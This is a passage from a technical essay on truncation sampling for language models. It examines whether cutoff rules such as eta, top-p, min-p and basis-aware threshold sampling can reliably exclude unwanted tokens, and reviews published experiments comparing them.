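Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can partly test the assumption. Noise adds probability to every token, including those in the support, so every token has a probability of at least $(1-\lambda_c)(1-\kappa)/V$, and off-support tokens have at most $(1-\lambda_c)(1+\kappa)/V$. With $\kappa=0.1$, every off-support token is therefore at most about 1.22 times as likely as the least likely token in that context. If most of the vocabulary is off-support, as one would expect after "She poured the coffee into the", a plot of token probabilities from highest to lowest should end in a long, nearly flat section.

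Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, did not find this pattern in Llama 3.1. They examined the shape of its distributions to design a compression method, not to study truncation. With snippets of *Hamlet* as context, probabilities mostly followed a power law from rank 6 to rank 100,000, usually falling from around $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-10}$, and then dropped even faster. With random Wikipedia articles as context, they fitted a power law to the most likely tenth of the vocabulary in over 100,000 distributions. The probability of the token at rank $t$ was roughly proportional to $t^{-1.8}$, with a mean $r^2$ of 0.923.

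If that slope continues to rank 100,000, the probability falls by a factor of about 4,000 between ranks 1,000 and 100,000. A drop by a factor of 1.22 covers only the last tenth of the ranks. For $\kappa$ to stay at 0.1, about 90% of the vocabulary would have to be true continuations in a typical context, quite possibly including "senate" after the coffee. It is much more plausible that $\kappa$ is not small.

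Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, reached a similar conclusion from the scores that go into softmax. They agree with Hewitt and colleagues that the model's output mixes a true distribution with noise, but they say it is a mistake to assume the noise is uniform. They plot the scores from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as it answers a mathematics question, and most form a bell curve, with a few likely tokens far above it. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so the noise probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail.

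Tang and colleagues use 1.9 as a typical standard deviation for the scores. If the noise scores for 50,257 tokens are drawn independently from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, about 70 tokens will lie at least three standard deviations above the mean. Each of these has at least 49 times the average noise probability, and the highest has around 480 times the average. If noise makes up 20% of the distribution, the highest noise token has a probability of about 0.002, which is above every tuned epsilon. If noise makes up 1%, its probability is about 0.0001, which is below every tuned epsilon but still more than 20 times the derived cutoff.

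Neither result establishes the shape of the noise. Hu and Tang's power law differs in shape from the bell curve of Tang and colleagues, and both describe the model's whole output, which includes rare legitimate tokens as well as noise. A sloping tail could therefore come partly from true probabilities. The data do rule out the combination of a near-uniform $Q$ and a support of reasonable size.

Other work gives a better idea of *which* unlikely tokens get too much probability. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, asked what language models predict when the context tells them little. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, they found that the last matrix, the one that produces the scores, contains a single direction that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. The model's probabilities then take the form

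$$P_\theta(x\mid c)\propto f(x)^{\rho_c}\,L_c(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the token's overall frequency, $L_c(x)$ is the evidence from the context, and the exponent $\rho_c$ sets how much frequency counts. (Liu and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the exponent, which has nothing to do with the $\lambda_c$ above.) The exponent is high at the start of a passage and falls as coherent context accumulates. When they joined two Wikipedia articles in the middle, it jumped at the join and then fell again.

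This fallback favours common tokens. If two tokens fit the context equally well and one is 10,000 times as frequent, an exponent of 0.5 makes the more frequent one 100 times as likely. The fallback also multiplies probabilities, whereas smoothing adds to them, so it doesn't guarantee each token a minimum probability or give an upper bound like $(1+\kappa)/V$.

If noise were additive and proportional to token frequency, a token that makes up 4% of all text would receive about 2,000 times the uniform share of the noise. With 1% noise, its probability would be 0.0004 in contexts where it doesn't belong, about 90 times the derived cutoff. The cutoff would therefore not remove it. This is a problem for exclusion because a harmful act can begin with a very common token, such as "Yes" in reply to a request that every remaining demonstrator would refuse.

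(The measurements have some gaps. Liu and colleagues took token frequencies from the Pile for every model, whatever its actual training data, and left out the rarest 30% of the vocabulary. In long contexts, the exponent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 even turned slightly negative, which suppresses common tokens.)

The fallback on frequency also counts against the entropy assumption. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that the output of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model moves closer to overall token frequencies as its entropy rises. We would expect this if high entropy often meant that the model had little information about the next token. Noise would then tend to increase with entropy, but the second bound lowers the cutoff as entropy rises. The finding isn't decisive, because the correlation could also come from contexts such as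 "The", where the true distribution is itself spread over common words. But the model is likely to lack information in a context that no remaining demonstrator would have written, which is also where the cutoff matters most.

Finlayson and colleagues derive a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. They start from a limit on how far the model underestimates true log-probabilities, as the next section explains.

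### What the bound covers after removal

The smoothing model describes only the leftover noise, not the other removed behaviours discussed in the previous section. For example, the mixture can treat the tokens of the fraudster's invented web address as draws from $Q$, and a cutoff above the noise then makes the address impossible to generate.

But truncation may not add much in this case. Suppose the address needs three tokens that no remaining demonstrator would write in those places. With near-uniform noise, each has a probability of at most 4.4 in a million, so the probability of all three together is at most about 8 in $10^{17}$, even without truncation. Restoring the zero matters more when a single token is enough to do harm. At 4.4 in a million, such a token could turn up 4,400 times in a billion draws.

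Generalised behaviour violates the assumption. Suppose a model has learned a removed behaviour from related text and gives its next token a probability of 0.1, although no remaining demonstrator would write it. In the mixture, all of that probability has to come from noise. Noise makes up at most 20% of the distribution, so $Q$ would have to give this one token a probability of at least 0.5, which is about 25,000 times the uniform value. Adjusting $\kappa$ can't correct an error that large. The mixture has no term for tokens that a model has wrongly learned to predict. The bound doesn't rule out combined behaviour either, since each of its tokens is in the support and the bound applies only to tokens outside it.

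A developer also can't tell from the cutoff whose language it has removed. Hewitt and colleagues list this as a limitation because they consider it very difficult to determine which kinds of sequences or sources of language truncation disallows. They also tested only English models. In their ethics statement, they warn that dropping the least likely tokens may stop a model from discussing names and topics that are already rare.

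A cutoff that would hide a fraudster can also hide an honest minority. In the previous section, a cutoff of 0.0003 removed a token with an overall probability of 0.0002, because the one demonstrator who would write it had a weight of only 0.1%. That cutoff would also remove the characteristic tokens of a remaining demonstrator with the same weight who writes in a dialect or about an obscure trade. The derived cutoff would keep those tokens, because their probability would be 45 times the cutoff.

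## Checking the cutoff against bounds on the model's errors

The cutoff derived from the smoothing model fails if the noise isn't close to uniform, and in real models it probably isn't. Finlayson and colleagues assume that the model never gives a token much less than its true probability, but assume nothing about the shape of the noise. From this they calculate a cutoff that excludes every token outside the support.

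### A cutoff for noise of any shape

As before, $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ in some context. Write $p^*_i$ for its true probability. The assumption is that some number $\delta$ limits how far the model underestimates any log-probability:

$$\ln p^*_i-\ln p_i\le\delta,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p_i\ge e^{-\delta}p^*_i.$$

Theorem 1 of the paper is that the model then overestimates no probability by more than $1-e^{-\delta}$. Probabilities sum to one, so anything the model adds to one token has to come from the others, and the assumption limits how much they can lose. To prove it, pick a token $i$ and add up the inequality over all the *other* tokens. Their model probabilities sum to $1-p_i$ and their true probabilities to $1-p^*_i$, so

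$$1-p_i\ge e^{-\delta}(1-p^*_i).$$

Rearranging gives

$$p_i-p^*_i\le(1-e^{-\delta})(1-p^*_i)\le1-e^{-\delta}.$$

A token outside the support has $p^*_i=0$, so its model probability is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. A rule that keeps only tokens with model probability above this bound therefore keeps only tokens in the support. This is the paper's Corollary 1.

No lower cutoff is guaranteed to remove every wrong token without a further assumption. Suppose the model gives every true token $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability and puts the remaining probability on a single wrong token. This model satisfies the original assumption, but the wrong token has probability $1-e^{-\delta}$, so any lower cutoff would keep it.

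Allowing for this worst case requires a much higher cutoff. If noise makes up at most 20% of the model's distribution, the model gives every token at least 0.8 times its true probability, and the cutoff is 0.2 because all the noise could fall on one token. When the same 20% was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, the cutoff was 4.4 in a million, about 46,000 times lower.

Unlike the smoothing model, the theorem also covers generalised behaviour. In the previous section's example, the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a token that no remaining demonstrator would write. The true tokens then share only 0.9, so the model must underestimate at least one of them by 10% or more. That makes $\delta$ at least $-\ln 0.9$ and the cutoff at least 0.1, which is high enough to exclude the token, but setting the cutoff this way requires knowing that $\delta$ is that large.

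### How accurate the model would have to be

A cutoff of $\tau$ is safe if no token's true probability is more than $1/(1-\tau)$ times the model's.

| Cutoff | Largest allowed ratio of true to model probability | Most tokens that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.0003 | 3,333 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 0.474 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |

The first row is the cutoff that Hewitt and colleagues tuned for the two largest GPT-2 models. The theorem justifies this cutoff only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than about 0.03%. If true probabilities can be 1.9 times the model's, the cutoff has to be about 0.47, which makes sampling close to always taking the top token.

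In many contexts, no token would pass a cutoff of 0.47. Threshold rules usually then select the most likely token, but the theorem doesn't cover this fallback. If that token belongs to a generalised behaviour, the fallback selects a token that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

The assumption is demanding partly because it applies to every token, however rare. Suppose a token has a true probability of two in a million and the model gives it one in a million. The ratio is 2, so the cutoff has to be 0.5, even though the model has misplaced only a millionth of the total probability. Language models tend to underestimate rare sequences, so errors like this are probably common.

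A limit on the *total* error avoids the problem. *Decoding Game* (Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2024) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn the model's distribution into the true one. If that amount is at most $\varepsilon$, the model can't have added more than $\varepsilon$ to any token's probability, so a cutoff of $\varepsilon$ excludes every token whose true probability is zero.

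Chen and colleagues derive this cutoff from a game in which one player chooses how to sample, and an opponent then picks a true distribution within distance $\varepsilon$ of the model's to make the sampled text as unlikely as possible. The opponent can reduce the true probability of any token to zero if the model gives it a probability of $\varepsilon$ or less. Sampling such a token even occasionally makes the expected penalty infinite, so the best strategy never samples one.

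In the coffee example with 5% uniform noise, the highest off-support probability is 0.01, for "senate". The total variation distance gives a cutoff of 0.024 and Theorem 1 gives 0.034. All three values keep the same four tokens. When the errors are larger, the two more cautious cutoffs remove more tokens than the lowest one does.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measured this distance for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing their predictions with how often each token came next in the Pile, their training text. The sample of about 84,000 contexts included short and long ones, and rare and common ones. In the best-fitting 20% of contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056. Even a cutoff guaranteed only for those contexts would be about 19 times the tuned value of 0.0003. In the other contexts, the distance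 ranged up to 1.

Some of the large distances are misleading. When a context occurs only once in the Pile, the observed frequencies give its single continuation a probability of one, so a model looks wrong even if it is reasonable to give other continuations some probability. But this can't explain large errors in common contexts. The largest model's distance was 0.79 for a fragment of Java code that occurs 14,151 times and breaks off just before the name of a text field. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the distance rose with the entropy of the real continuations (rank correlation 0.81 for the largest model). The guaranteed cutoff is therefore highest where there are many legitimate continuations, each with a low probability.

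Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, offer a partial explanation. They analyse a single context with $k$ equally likely continuations and calculate how training separates the scores of those $k$ tokens from the scores of all other tokens. Late in training, the remaining error is roughly proportional to $k$ divided by training time. The error here almost equals the off-support mass, so a context with 100 continuations has about 100 times as much off-support mass as a context with one. Hewitt and colleagues assumed the opposite, that the limit on noise tightens as entropy rises. The calculation is for an idealised output layer, but Zucchet and colleagues report the same pattern in language models trained on real text.

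### The softmax bottleneck

A cutoff can't drop a token and keep a less likely one, so dropping a wrong token whose probability is overestimated also means dropping any good tokens ranked below it. Finlayson and colleagues try to avoid this by using one known source of the model's errors, the *softmax bottleneck*.

A model calculates all its scores from a hidden state that has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently. GPT-2 XL, for example, calculates 50,257 scores from 1,600 numbers. A change in the hidden state that raises one token's score also raises the scores of tokens with similar rows in the output matrix. After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives " Swift" a probability of 0.43 and the fragment " Sw" a probability of 0.0022. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that " Sw" gets this probability because its row is similar to the row for " Swift".

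A model's log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with one row for each token and one column for each context. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers, this table has rank at most $d+1$, so every column is a weighted sum of the same $d+1$ columns. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model must get some probabilities wrong, however long it trains. Yang and colleagues, who described the bottleneck in 2018, conjectured that the true table for natural language does have a higher rank.

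### The basis-aware test

If the bottleneck causes the errors, the output matrix reveals which errors are possible. Call this matrix $W$ and the hidden state $h$, so that the scores are $Wh$. The first section gave the gradient of the loss with respect to each score. Averaged over the tokens that might come next, it is $p_j-p^*_j$, and the gradient with respect to the hidden state is therefore $W^{\top}(p-p^*)$. If the hidden state minimises the loss, this gradient is zero:

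$$W^{\top}p^*=W^{\top}p.$$

The average of the tokens' rows, weighted by probability, is the same under the true distribution as under the model's. $p^*$ is unknown, but it must satisfy these $d$ equations, whose right-hand sides are known. If every distribution that satisfies them gives token $i$ nonzero probability, then token $i$ must be in the support of $p^*$. This is Theorem 2 of the paper.

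The equations alone usually allow too many distributions to prove much. Finlayson and colleagues therefore add the earlier assumption as a cap on each token's true probability, which can be at most $e^{\delta}$ times the model's. Their method, *basis-aware threshold sampling*, draws a token from the model and searches for a distribution that satisfies the equations and the caps but gives this token zero probability. If one exists, the method rejects the token and draws again; otherwise, it accepts the token. All the conditions are linear, so standard linear programming software can do the search.

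With the caps alone, the test is the same as a plain cutoff (Corollary 2). If token $i$ has zero probability, the others can hold at most $e^{\delta}(1-p_i)$ between them, so their total can reach one only if $p_i\le1-e^{-\delta}$. Adding the equations can only eliminate candidate distributions, so at the same $\delta$ the basis-aware test keeps every token that the plain cutoff keeps, and sometimes more. By recovering legitimate tokens, it makes a larger and safer $\delta$ practical.

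The paper illustrates this with a model that has three tokens and a hidden state of one number. The matrix entries for the tokens are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the hidden state is 2.55. Softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the average of the entries weighted by these probabilities is 0.585. Each token's true probability can be at most 1.9 times the model's. The table shows what the other two tokens' true probabilities would have to be if one token's were zero.

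| Token | Model's probability | Cap | Needed if this token has zero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | token 2: 0.70, token 3: 0.30 | possible, so reject |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | token 1: 1.14, token 3: −0.14 | impossible, so keep |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.32 | token 1: 0.78, token 2: 0.22 | token 1 exceeds its cap, so keep |

The test keeps the least likely token and rejects one that is about twice as likely. A plain cutoff based on the same ratio of 1.9 would be 0.474 and keep only token 2. The test rejects token 1 because the assumptions don't prove it is in the support, though it may still be.

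The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio. With 1.7 instead of 1.9, the test would keep all three tokens, and with 2.4 it would keep only token 2.

### Results with GPT-2 and later models

In 2023, Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on the four sizes of GPT-2, by then an old model. They had the models continue 5,000 passages of 35 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They compared the results with those of ordinary truncation rules, mainly eta sampling. For a fair comparison, they chose settings so that both methods would reject the same share of tokens in human-written text.

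At the settings that suited ordinary truncation best, neither approach consistently had the higher MAUVE score. At stricter settings, closer to always taking the top token, the basis-aware version of eta sampling scored higher on every model:

| GPT-2 size | Eta sampling | Basis-aware eta sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

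Crowd workers who compared pairs of continuations showed little preference between the methods. At one setting, they preferred the basis-aware text in 43% of pairs and the ordinary text in 38%. At a stricter setting, the split was 48% to 47%. The remaining pairs were ties.

The method is slow: a commercial solver took close to a minute at best, and sometimes longer, to solve the full problem for one token. Finlayson and colleagues reduced this to about a second by replacing the 700 to 1,200 equations with the 20 that preserve most of the matrix's structure. Dropping equations can make the test reject more tokens but never accept more, so the guarantee still holds. Tokens above the plain cutoff need no search, and the average time was about 0.1 seconds per token. Listing the whole allowed set would still require a search for every token in the vocabulary. In some contexts, a version based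 on epsilon sampling accepted no tokens.

The pilot didn't test exclusion. It took $\delta$ from the settings of ordinary truncation rules, not from a measurement of the model's error, so accepting a token didn't prove that it was in the support. After a prompt listing several capitals and ending "The capital of Ghana is", the test accepted " Acc", the start of Accra, but also " Kum", presumably the start of Kumasi, which isn't the capital. Some web page may well make that mistake, in which case " Kum" *is* in the support of web text. Someone who wanted to exclude false answers would still count accepting it as a failure.

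Chen and colleagues later tested basis-aware eta sampling on GPT-2 and two larger models, choosing the best setting for each method by MAUVE. On Llama-2-7B it scored 89.0 (converted to the same scale), the highest of the seven methods they compared, against 85.3 for top-p. On GPT-J-6B it scored 82.6, ahead of top-p but slightly behind their own method, and on GPT-2 it never clearly beat top-p. They also note that it takes more computation. Like Finlayson and colleagues, they measured text quality but not how often a sampled token was outside the support. For their own method, they relaxed the theory's limits and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.95 or 0.99, so its good scores aren't evidence for the guaranteed cutoff.

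### Whether the bottleneck causes the errors

The basis-aware test corrects only errors that the bottleneck causes. Finlayson and colleagues found that MAUVE rose when they used more of the equations, and take this as direct evidence that the bottleneck matters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still cites their paper as evidence that the bottleneck limits models in practice. Chen and colleagues doubt that the bottleneck accounts for every source of overestimation.

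More recent results support the doubt. Izzo tested how closely any scores with the same rank limit as a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model could match the observed frequencies in the sample. The best match was far closer than even the largest trained model achieved, so the bottleneck explains little of the error in those contexts. Izzo leaves open whether this holds for many more contexts. Zucchet and colleagues prove that a hidden state with $2k$ numbers can represent any set of $k$ equally likely continuations, if the rest of the network can supply the ideal hidden state. For GPT-2 XL, that covers sets of up to 800 tokens, so the bottleneck should matter mainly in very open contexts, such as "My name is".

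Training can fail to find a distribution that a model is able to represent. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show this with an artificial language in which every text is one symbol repeated, so after the first symbol only one token has a true probability above zero. A small transformer can represent this language almost perfectly, and with 16,384 symbols the trained model repeated its starting symbol correctly. With 131,072 symbols it switched to other symbols, even though each symbol had appeared about 300 times in training and Godey and Artzi tried several learning rates. They trace the failure to the output layer, which passes only a small part of the training signal back to the rest of the network.

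This undermines Theorem 2, because its equations hold only if the hidden state minimises the loss in the given context. They are least reliable in a context that no remaining demonstrator would have written, since training had no text there on which to minimise the loss. If the equations are wrong, the test can accept an off-support token that a plain cutoff with the same $\delta$ would have dropped. The plain cutoff is therefore safer for excluding a behaviour.

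*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) describes wrong tokens above the cutoff as a problem that truncation can't solve, but a less severe one than a badly chosen cutoff, because most wrong tokens are in the tail. That judgment is reasonable for prose, but not for outputs where a single wrong token can do harm.

### What the true distribution means for chosen demonstrators

All of these bounds depend on the true distribution of natural language, which is ill-defined. Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution behind internet text in its place. In a 2024 presentation, they illustrate the difficulty with Van Gogh's painting of his bedroom. Nobody can check the colour of the real floor, because bombing destroyed the house in 1944.

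Someone who chooses the demonstrators has a clearer target, because the true distribution is then what those people would write. It may be possible to ask some of them, even about contexts absent from the training data. But asking them won't establish $\delta$ precisely enough. Estimating a true probability of one half with a standard error of 0.03% of its value would take about 11 million independent answers in a single context, and a cutoff of 0.0003 requires that accuracy for every token.

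Adding a demonstrator with a weight of one in a million changes the true distribution by at most a millionth in total variation distance, but it could add thousands of tokens to the support. A model that is close to the distribution with this person is almost equally close to the one without, so measuring its accuracy can't show whose behaviour it would reproduce. A guaranteed cutoff therefore keeps only tokens that are in the support of *every* distribution within the error bound, which also removes rare tokens that the other demonstrators do write.

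That loss is fairly easy to measure. *The Truncation Blind Spot* defines an exclusion rate, the share of tokens in human text that a truncation rule would drop. A developer could calculate this rate on text that the remaining demonstrators wrote and the model hasn't seen, without a theory of how people write.

The remaining demonstrators' text can't be used to measure how well the cutoff excludes tokens they would never choose, because it shows only what they did write. Someone has to prepare contexts, mark the tokens that none of these demonstrators would choose, and look up the model's probability for each. The cutoff must be at least as high as the largest of these probabilities, and it may have to be higher in other contexts.

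## Choosing among top-k, nucleus, epsilon and eta sampling

The guaranteed cutoffs are too strict for everyday use, so developers pick a ready-made truncation rule and a setting for it. Top-k, nucleus (top-p), epsilon and eta sampling all keep the tokens the model considers most probable, and in any one context they differ only in how many they keep. A later section covers the proof that most truncation rules are nested in this way.

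### The four rules as algorithms

The rules choose their allowed sets as follows:

- Top-k sorts the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the first $k$.
- Top-p sorts them the same way, adds up the probabilities from the top and stops once the total reaches $p$. It keeps every token it has counted, including the one that brought the total to $p$.
- Epsilon keeps every token with a probability above $\epsilon$.
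- Eta first computes the entropy $h=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ and then the cutoff $\eta=\min(\epsilon,\ \alpha e^{-h})$. It keeps every token above $\eta$. Hewitt and colleagues, who derived this form from their smoothing model, set $\alpha=\sqrt{\epsilon}$ so that there is only one number to choose.

Epsilon sampling can reject every token, in which case software usually keeps the most likely one. Eta sampling never needs this fallback if $\alpha$ is less than 1. The entropy $h$ is the average of $-\ln p_i$, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those values, $-\ln p_{\max}$. The most likely token therefore has a probability of at least $e^{-h}$, which is above the cutoff.

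### Two test distributions

Two invented distributions show how the rules differ. In both, 50,000 noise tokens (tokens outside the true support) share a total probability of 0.005 equally, so each has a probability of one in ten million. In the narrow distribution, four good tokens have probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. In the wide one, 5,000 good tokens share 0.995 equally, so each has a probability of 0.000199.

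The settings are $k=40$, $p=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.0003$, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.0173.

| Rule | Narrow: good tokens kept (of 4) | Narrow: noise tokens kept | Wide: good tokens kept (of 5,000) | Wide: noise tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 4 | 36 | 40 | 0 |
| Top-p | 1 | 0 | 4,774 | 0 |
| Epsilon | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eta | 4 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

Top-k with k = 40 keeps 40 tokens even in the narrow case, where only four are good and the other 36 are noise. Those 36 have a combined probability of 3.6 in a million, so a billion draws would include about 3,600 noise tokens. In the wide case, top-k drops 99.2% of the good tokens.

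Top-p stops after one token in the narrow case because the first token's probability, 0.96, already exceeds the 0.95 threshold. This loses three good tokens, which make up 3.5% of the true distribution. In the wide case, it needs 4,774 tokens to reach 0.95.

Epsilon sampling handles the narrow case perfectly, but in the wide case every good token falls just below the 0.0003 threshold, so the fallback picks a single token.

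Eta sampling adjusts its cutoff to the entropy of the distribution. The narrow distribution has an entropy of 0.27 nats, so $\alpha e^{-h}$ is 0.013, which is above 0.0003, and the cutoff stays at 0.0003. The wide distribution has an entropy of 8.56 nats, which lowers the cutoff to 3.3 in a million. A good token's probability is 60 times higher than this cutoff, and a noise token's is 33 times lower.

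Eta's perfect result depends on the noise being uniform. If the noise tokens' scores followed the bell curve described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.9, about 130 noise tokens would exceed eta's cutoff in the wide case, and about one draw in 1,100 would select one of them. In the narrow case, the cutoff is about 90 times higher, so probably no noise tokens would exceed it.

Top-k removes all the noise only if at least $k$ good tokens rank above it. Top-p does so only if the good tokens that rank above all the noise have a total probability of at least $p$. This is impossible if noise makes up more than $1-p$ of the distribution. With 20% noise, for example, top-p at 0.95 keeps at least three quarters of the noise's probability. Epsilon and eta sampling remove all the noise only if every noise token's probability is at or below their cutoffs, however many noise tokens there are.

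### The GPT-2 experiments of 2022

Hewitt and colleagues tested top-p, epsilon and eta on the four sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019. Each model continued the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 1,024 words. The table gives MAUVE scores out of 100 for the best setting found for each rule. The scores without truncation come from an earlier paper on MAUVE.

| Rule | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
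|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 58.9 | 37.3 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| Top-p | 87.4 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| Epsilon | 87.4 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Eta | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 94.2 |

Truncation helped every model, and the two smaller ones most. The choice of rule hardly mattered, since each model's three scores are within 0.6 points of each other.

Human judges preferred eta to top-p in the larger of two studies, by 159 judgments to 118, or 53% to 40% (p = 0.0138), and called 17 pairs equal. They read the opening of a document and the last 70 tokens of two continuations, both generated by GPT-2 large, and chose the ending that more plausibly came from the same document. A smaller study, with 100 judgments per pair, also compared both rules with human text, and judges preferred the human text to either rule by a similar margin. Neither study included epsilon.

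Another test measured how well each rule helps a model stop repeating itself. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times, as in "media proprietor and media proprietor and media proprietor". The table shows how often the models kept repeating.

| Rule | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
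| Epsilon | 28% | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Eta | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

Their explanation is that once a phrase has repeated several times, the model gives nearly all the probability to its continuation, and top-p may then keep only one token, as in the narrow case.

When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 allows no other continuation, while epsilon and eta keep several. But when Hewitt and colleagues prompted the model with a list of countries and their capitals, top-p kept only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta also kept continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions.

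### Min-p and top-nσ

Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets the cutoff at a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff is 0.048 in the narrow case, so only the top token passes. In the wide case, the cutoff is about 0.00001, which keeps all 5,000 good tokens and excludes the noise.

Top-nσ works on the scores before softmax. It keeps a token if its score is within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Probability is proportional to the exponential of the score, so this condition is the same as

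$$p_i\ge e^{-n\sigma}\,p_{\max}.$$

Top-nσ is therefore a version of min-p in which the fraction depends on how spread out the scores are. With $n=1$ and a standard deviation of 1.9, the fraction is about 0.15. Changing the temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same number, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Top-k does too, because temperature doesn't change the ranking.

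Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more varied text than other rules, and the ICLR conference selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalysed the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) and disagreed.

In the min-p paper's human study, participants rated text for quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the ratings, those for sampling without truncation. They compared min-p with each alternative on both measures at each temperature, and min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over no truncation at temperature 3 remained significant. The original paper had pooled all its settings, including one with a poor choice of $p$ for top-p,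 into a single test.

The min-p researchers then added the missing ratings to their results table and ran a second human study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led in the second study mainly in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others, so someone who wanted the best text wouldn't choose those conditions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large test on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They compared the rules after trying the same number of settings for each, because trying more settings and reporting only the best makes a rule look better. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. After min-p's developers objected to the prompt format, a second run gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models.

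The critique is convincing about the evidence it examines, though its new experiments cover only one benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether all the rules perform about equally well when tuned equally. They also accept that the original data weakly suggest a benefit from min-p at high temperatures.

### Truncation at high temperatures

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, September 2026) tested when truncation improves accuracy. Thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters were run at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

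Without truncation, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. At the higher temperature, many more of the six models' outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but the number of wrong answers didn't rise. In the two degenerate outputs that La Rosa prints, the model starts solving the problem sensibly but ends in a string of unrelated words.

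La Rosa ran the truncation rules on four fragile models at temperature 1.3, and every rule improved accuracy. On each model and task, the best rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. These are the MMLU-Pro results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of numerical precision:

| Sampling method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7, no truncation | 47.8% |
| Temperature 1.3, no truncation | 7.0% |
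| Temperature 1.3, top-p 0.95 | 16.0% |
| Temperature 1.3, top-k 40 | 26.8% |
| Temperature 1.3, min-p 0.05 | 39.5% |
| Temperature 1.3, top-nσ 1.0 | 48.8% |

The order varied between models, and La Rosa doesn't rank the rules. On six models that kept their accuracy, no rule had a clear benefit at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. This helps explain the min-p dispute, because the original tests of min-p and top-nσ used temperatures of 1.5 to 3.

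The narrow distribution shows why top-p can do so badly here. Temperature 1.3 raises the total probability of the noise from 0.5% to 16%. If the software applies temperature before truncation, the four good tokens have only 84% of the probability, so top-p adds about 34,600 noise tokens to reach 95% and then draws noise about 12% of the time. If the software truncates first, top-p keeps one good token at any temperature. In La Rosa's test, truncating first raised top-p's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B from 16.0% to 37.5%.

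These results have limits. Each task had only 50 questions, each rule had only one setting, and La Rosa identified the best rule for each model after seeing the results. The study also measured correct answers, which a model can give even if it sometimes draws a token from outside the support. (A later section covers safety at high temperatures.)

### Choosing a rule for exclusion

When the goal is to exclude bad tokens, keeping one does far more harm than losing a good token, so the better rule in the narrow case changes. Top-p loses 3.5% of the true distribution, while top-k keeps noise with a probability of 3.6 in a million. Top-p is therefore better if keeping a bad token is at least about 9,700 times as harmful as losing a good one. That ratio is reasonable if the bad token could start an act of sabotage, and allowing only "Trump" after "Donald" is then a minor mistake.

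Top-p is less suitable in open contexts, however, because it keeps adding tokens until it reaches its target probability, whether or not they are good. Eta and min-p also become more permissive there, since their cutoffs fall as the distribution flattens. Finlayson and colleagues describe rules that vary the cutoff in this way as heuristics for guessing where the model's errors are smaller. Eta's cutoff is correct only if there is less noise at high entropy, and the evidence in the previous two sections mostly suggests the opposite.

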